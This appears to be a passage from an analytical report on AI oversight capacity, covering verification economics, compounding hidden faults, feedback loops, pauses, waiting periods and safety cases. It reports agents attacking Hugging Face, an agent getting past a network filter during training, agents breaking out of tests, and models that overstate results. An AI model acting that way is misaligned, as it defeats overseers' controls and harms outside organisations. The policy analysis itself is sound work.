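Tests cover only what somebody thought to specify, and AI reviewers that share blind spots with the agents can miss the same faults. The counterargument is that human reviewers also miss faults, often more of them, so a company that replaces tired reviewers with good software may end up safer. People had missed the bugs behind earlier incidents at Anthropic, and an AI reviewer would have caught a third of them.

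This objection is probably right about ordinary faults, but it is weaker for the rare faults that the argument is about. An unusual fault may be one that no test covers and that every model overlooks for the same reason, whereas a person might notice it or overlook it for a different reason. If the reviewer is an earlier version of the model that did the work, it may also have learned from the same flawed training environments.

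The published figures don't show whether unreviewed work could lead to catastrophe. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total, but this doesn't show how many harmful actions it let through. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies review past work to measure how well their oversight caught errors, and they rank this among the metrics that take the most effort.

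### Competition keeps companies from slowing down

A company might keep running more agents than it can review, rather than cut back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why. The cost of having AI do a task falls rapidly, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. As the gap grows, agents can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Verification becomes the scarce resource, and the most valuable companies are those that can vouch for a result and pay if it is wrong.

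An invented example shows why a company might release unchecked work even when checking it would be better overall. Suppose a piece of work is worth €100,000 to the company and would cost €30,000 to check. Unchecked, it causes €50,000 of harm on average, of which the company pays €10,000 and other people bear the rest. Checking prevents all the harm.

| | Left unchecked | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Company's gain | €90,000 | €70,000 |
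| Gain to everyone, including the company | €50,000 | €70,000 |

The company earns €20,000 more by skipping the check, and a rival that skips it can charge less. Catalini and colleagues expect the number of people who can verify work to fall as well, because companies hire fewer beginners to learn the job and experts who correct AI's work are training it to replace them.

This is a theory, and its conclusion depends on how much of the harm the company pays for. If the company had to pay the full €50,000, it would check. Liability and insurance could therefore achieve much of what a safety rule would, at least for ordinary losses. They work poorly for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns.

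#### Evidence from the AI companies

AI companies' recent behaviour partly supports the premise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In early 2026 it loosened the promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk, at least, would never agree to one.

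That prediction was too sweeping. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back training since then, somewhat to their own disadvantage. Safety can also be good for business, because customers and recruits may prefer a careful company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join.

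Customers and recruits can reward a developer only for what they can see. They will hear that a model was delayed, but they can't know whether anyone read the environments it was trained in. Developers can still slow down, but competition makes thorough checking of work that outsiders can't see one of the easiest things to cut.

### Faults that accumulate

A mistake that does no harm today can remain in a system for years. For unreviewed work to end in catastrophe, such mistakes have to build up faster than people remove them. In AI research, a simple formula shows what this depends on:

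hidden faults in the next model = k × hidden faults in this model + new faults

Here k is the average number of hidden faults that each hidden fault in one model leaves in the next, after people have found and fixed what they can. Suppose each generation also adds ten new faults. If k is 0.5, because people remove half of the old faults each time, the total levels off at 20. If k is 0.9, it levels off at 100. But if k is 1.1, because a flawed model writes flawed training tasks faster than people correct them, the total keeps growing, to about 160 after ten generations and about 570 after twenty.

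Nobody has measured k, but it is probably below one for most faults, because a model that works badly is easy to notice. Faults that make a model look better than it is, such as a tendency to overstate results, are the most likely to go unnoticed, because companies keep models that score well.

A company that keeps its earlier models can also return to the last good one and train again if it discovers that a later one is unsound. This is a strong protection, and most industries have nothing like it. But the company has to know which model was the last good one. It also has to find everything that later models produced, including code and training data, and its researchers may no longer understand those systems well enough to do so. It would lose months of progress while its rivals carried on. Returning to an earlier model also can't recall a model that someone has stolen or undo an attack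 that has already happened.

Most hidden faults would waste money or lower quality, and even a thousand of them might endanger nobody. A catastrophe also requires a model that attempts seriously harmful actions and is able to carry them out. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses OpenAI's July incident, in which agents attacked Hugging Face but did little damage. Amodei argues that a group with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but he gives no calculation.

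### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI behind this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them each have their own speed limits. A hospital or a power company adopts new software slowly because it has to test it, train staff and satisfy regulators, and it takes the most care where mistakes would do the most harm. Although a model may improve within months, the hospital still takes years to change, so people have time to find faults while the stakes are low.

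Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. An AI system can do great damage only if someone gives it the means, and people are unlikely to hand important decisions to a system that has failed at small ones. An agent that pursued its orders with no regard for consequences would cause plenty of trouble in minor jobs before anyone put it in charge of a factory. People also do not have to read each step to stay in control. Engineers already use audits, limited permissions, automatic shut-offs and systems that fail safely to manage machines faster and stronger than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control, so review capacity would grow with demand.

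If they are right, several premises are false. Consequential work would be the last to go unreviewed, companies with poor safety would lose customers, and problems would come to light before they accumulated. Uber and Cruise both gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, which offers some support for this view.

The events of 2026 fit parts of both views. Agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, but people found them, and the known damage was small. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is real in hospitals, but it gives much less protection inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on the day it finishes training. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Road accidents are also visible at once, whereas a fault in a training environment may not show until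 two models later, and people may never trace it to its source.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Their argument challenges the fear that AI will improve itself so fast that review never catches up.

A feedback loop can speed up AI research without making progress keep accelerating. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI helps researchers find a further 0.6% that they would otherwise have missed, which helps them find another 0.36%, and so on. These gains add up to 2.5%, a substantial boost, but no more. If each improvement led to a larger one instead, progress would keep accelerating until something else limited it.

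The *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* lists several things that could keep the loop weak: the growing difficulty of finding new improvements, the need to retrain each model from scratch, and the cost of large experiments. It concludes that none of these is decisive and that a period of dramatically faster progress is a real possibility. The experts in Toner and colleagues' workshop disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off. New data may not settle the disagreement, because each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works and can interpret the same data differently.

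If the loop doesn't sustain itself, the most extreme version of the argument is less likely to hold, and people have more time to respond. But review would still be a problem, because if AI permanently doubled the pace of research without any runaway, people would have twice as much to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an Anthropic risk report, saying that its argument misses the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

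### Holding work to the speed of oversight

If work is being done faster than it can be reviewed, companies could slow the work so that review can catch up. They could stop for a while, limit the pace permanently, or require evidence of safety before each large step.

#### Pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

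A pause gives reviewers time to clear a backlog but doesn't make them faster. The engineer with twenty agents was 40 hours behind after twenty working days. If she switched her agents off, she could catch up in five days, but once she switched them back on, she would fall behind by two hours a day again. A pause has a lasting effect only if the company uses it to change something, as OpenAI did when it tightened its alerts.

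Pausing takes time, and Favaro and Clark argue in *When AI builds itself* that if one company paused alone, the main effect would be to change which company leads. To give everyone more time, several leading companies in several countries would have to pause, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause on those terms. They admit that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheated could take the lead.

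#### A slower pace

In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. He asked companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and he asked democratic governments and companies to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. He also wanted the United States to seek agreement with authoritarian governments where possible. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making models safer.

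On 30 November Amodei added a proposal for legislation with five principles, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait. For 14 days after training, it does not use any model that advances the frontier for this research, although approved models can still work on safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that the period could grow.

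A waiting period would give people more time for review. If ten people study each new model, a 14-day wait gives them about 100 working days in total, while a wait of 60 to 90 days gives them roughly 430 to 640. The wait would slow research less than a full pause, because older models could continue the work. But those models would also keep producing work for people to check, so the wait would not reduce the daily backlog.

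Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment, though smaller research projects continue.

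Other companies may not match Anthropic's restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker is a partisan website and a weak source, but if the count is right, Anthropic's restraint hasn't slowed Google.

Some critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei now says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Others think the plan is too weak. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*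 (2026). Ghaffary reports that President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" in September and rejected new rules.

The outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies aren't giving evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access, evaluators would also depend on summaries.

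#### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to produce them. A similar rule for AI would bar a company from starting a large training run until an independent reviewer had accepted its safety case. Amodei's proposal comes close to this. It would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would let authorities block models that fall short.

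This ties the pace of work to the capacity for review, unlike a pause or a fixed waiting period. If the reviewers can judge only three cases a year, the company can start only three such runs. Reviewers also need only read one argument and test its weakest points, rather than check the millions of actions behind it.

A safety case takes expert time on both sides and delays each run, and the delay could be long if few people are qualified to judge. A safety case can also be wrong or incomplete. METR's review of the Anthropic risk report is an example of what a good outside reader can find. Besides finding the gap in the argument, METR doubted evidence from staff surveys, because its own research shows how hard it is to get accurate answers that way.

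Thezvi doubts that the law could specify safety cases in a way that would stop an unwilling company from producing an empty one. Because safety cases are long, there is also a risk that companies will have agents write them. Reviewers would then be judging agents' work from accounts written by agents.

Amodei's principles are still proposals. Anthropic has said it will delay its next model again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January, but for now Anthropic itself decides whether it is.
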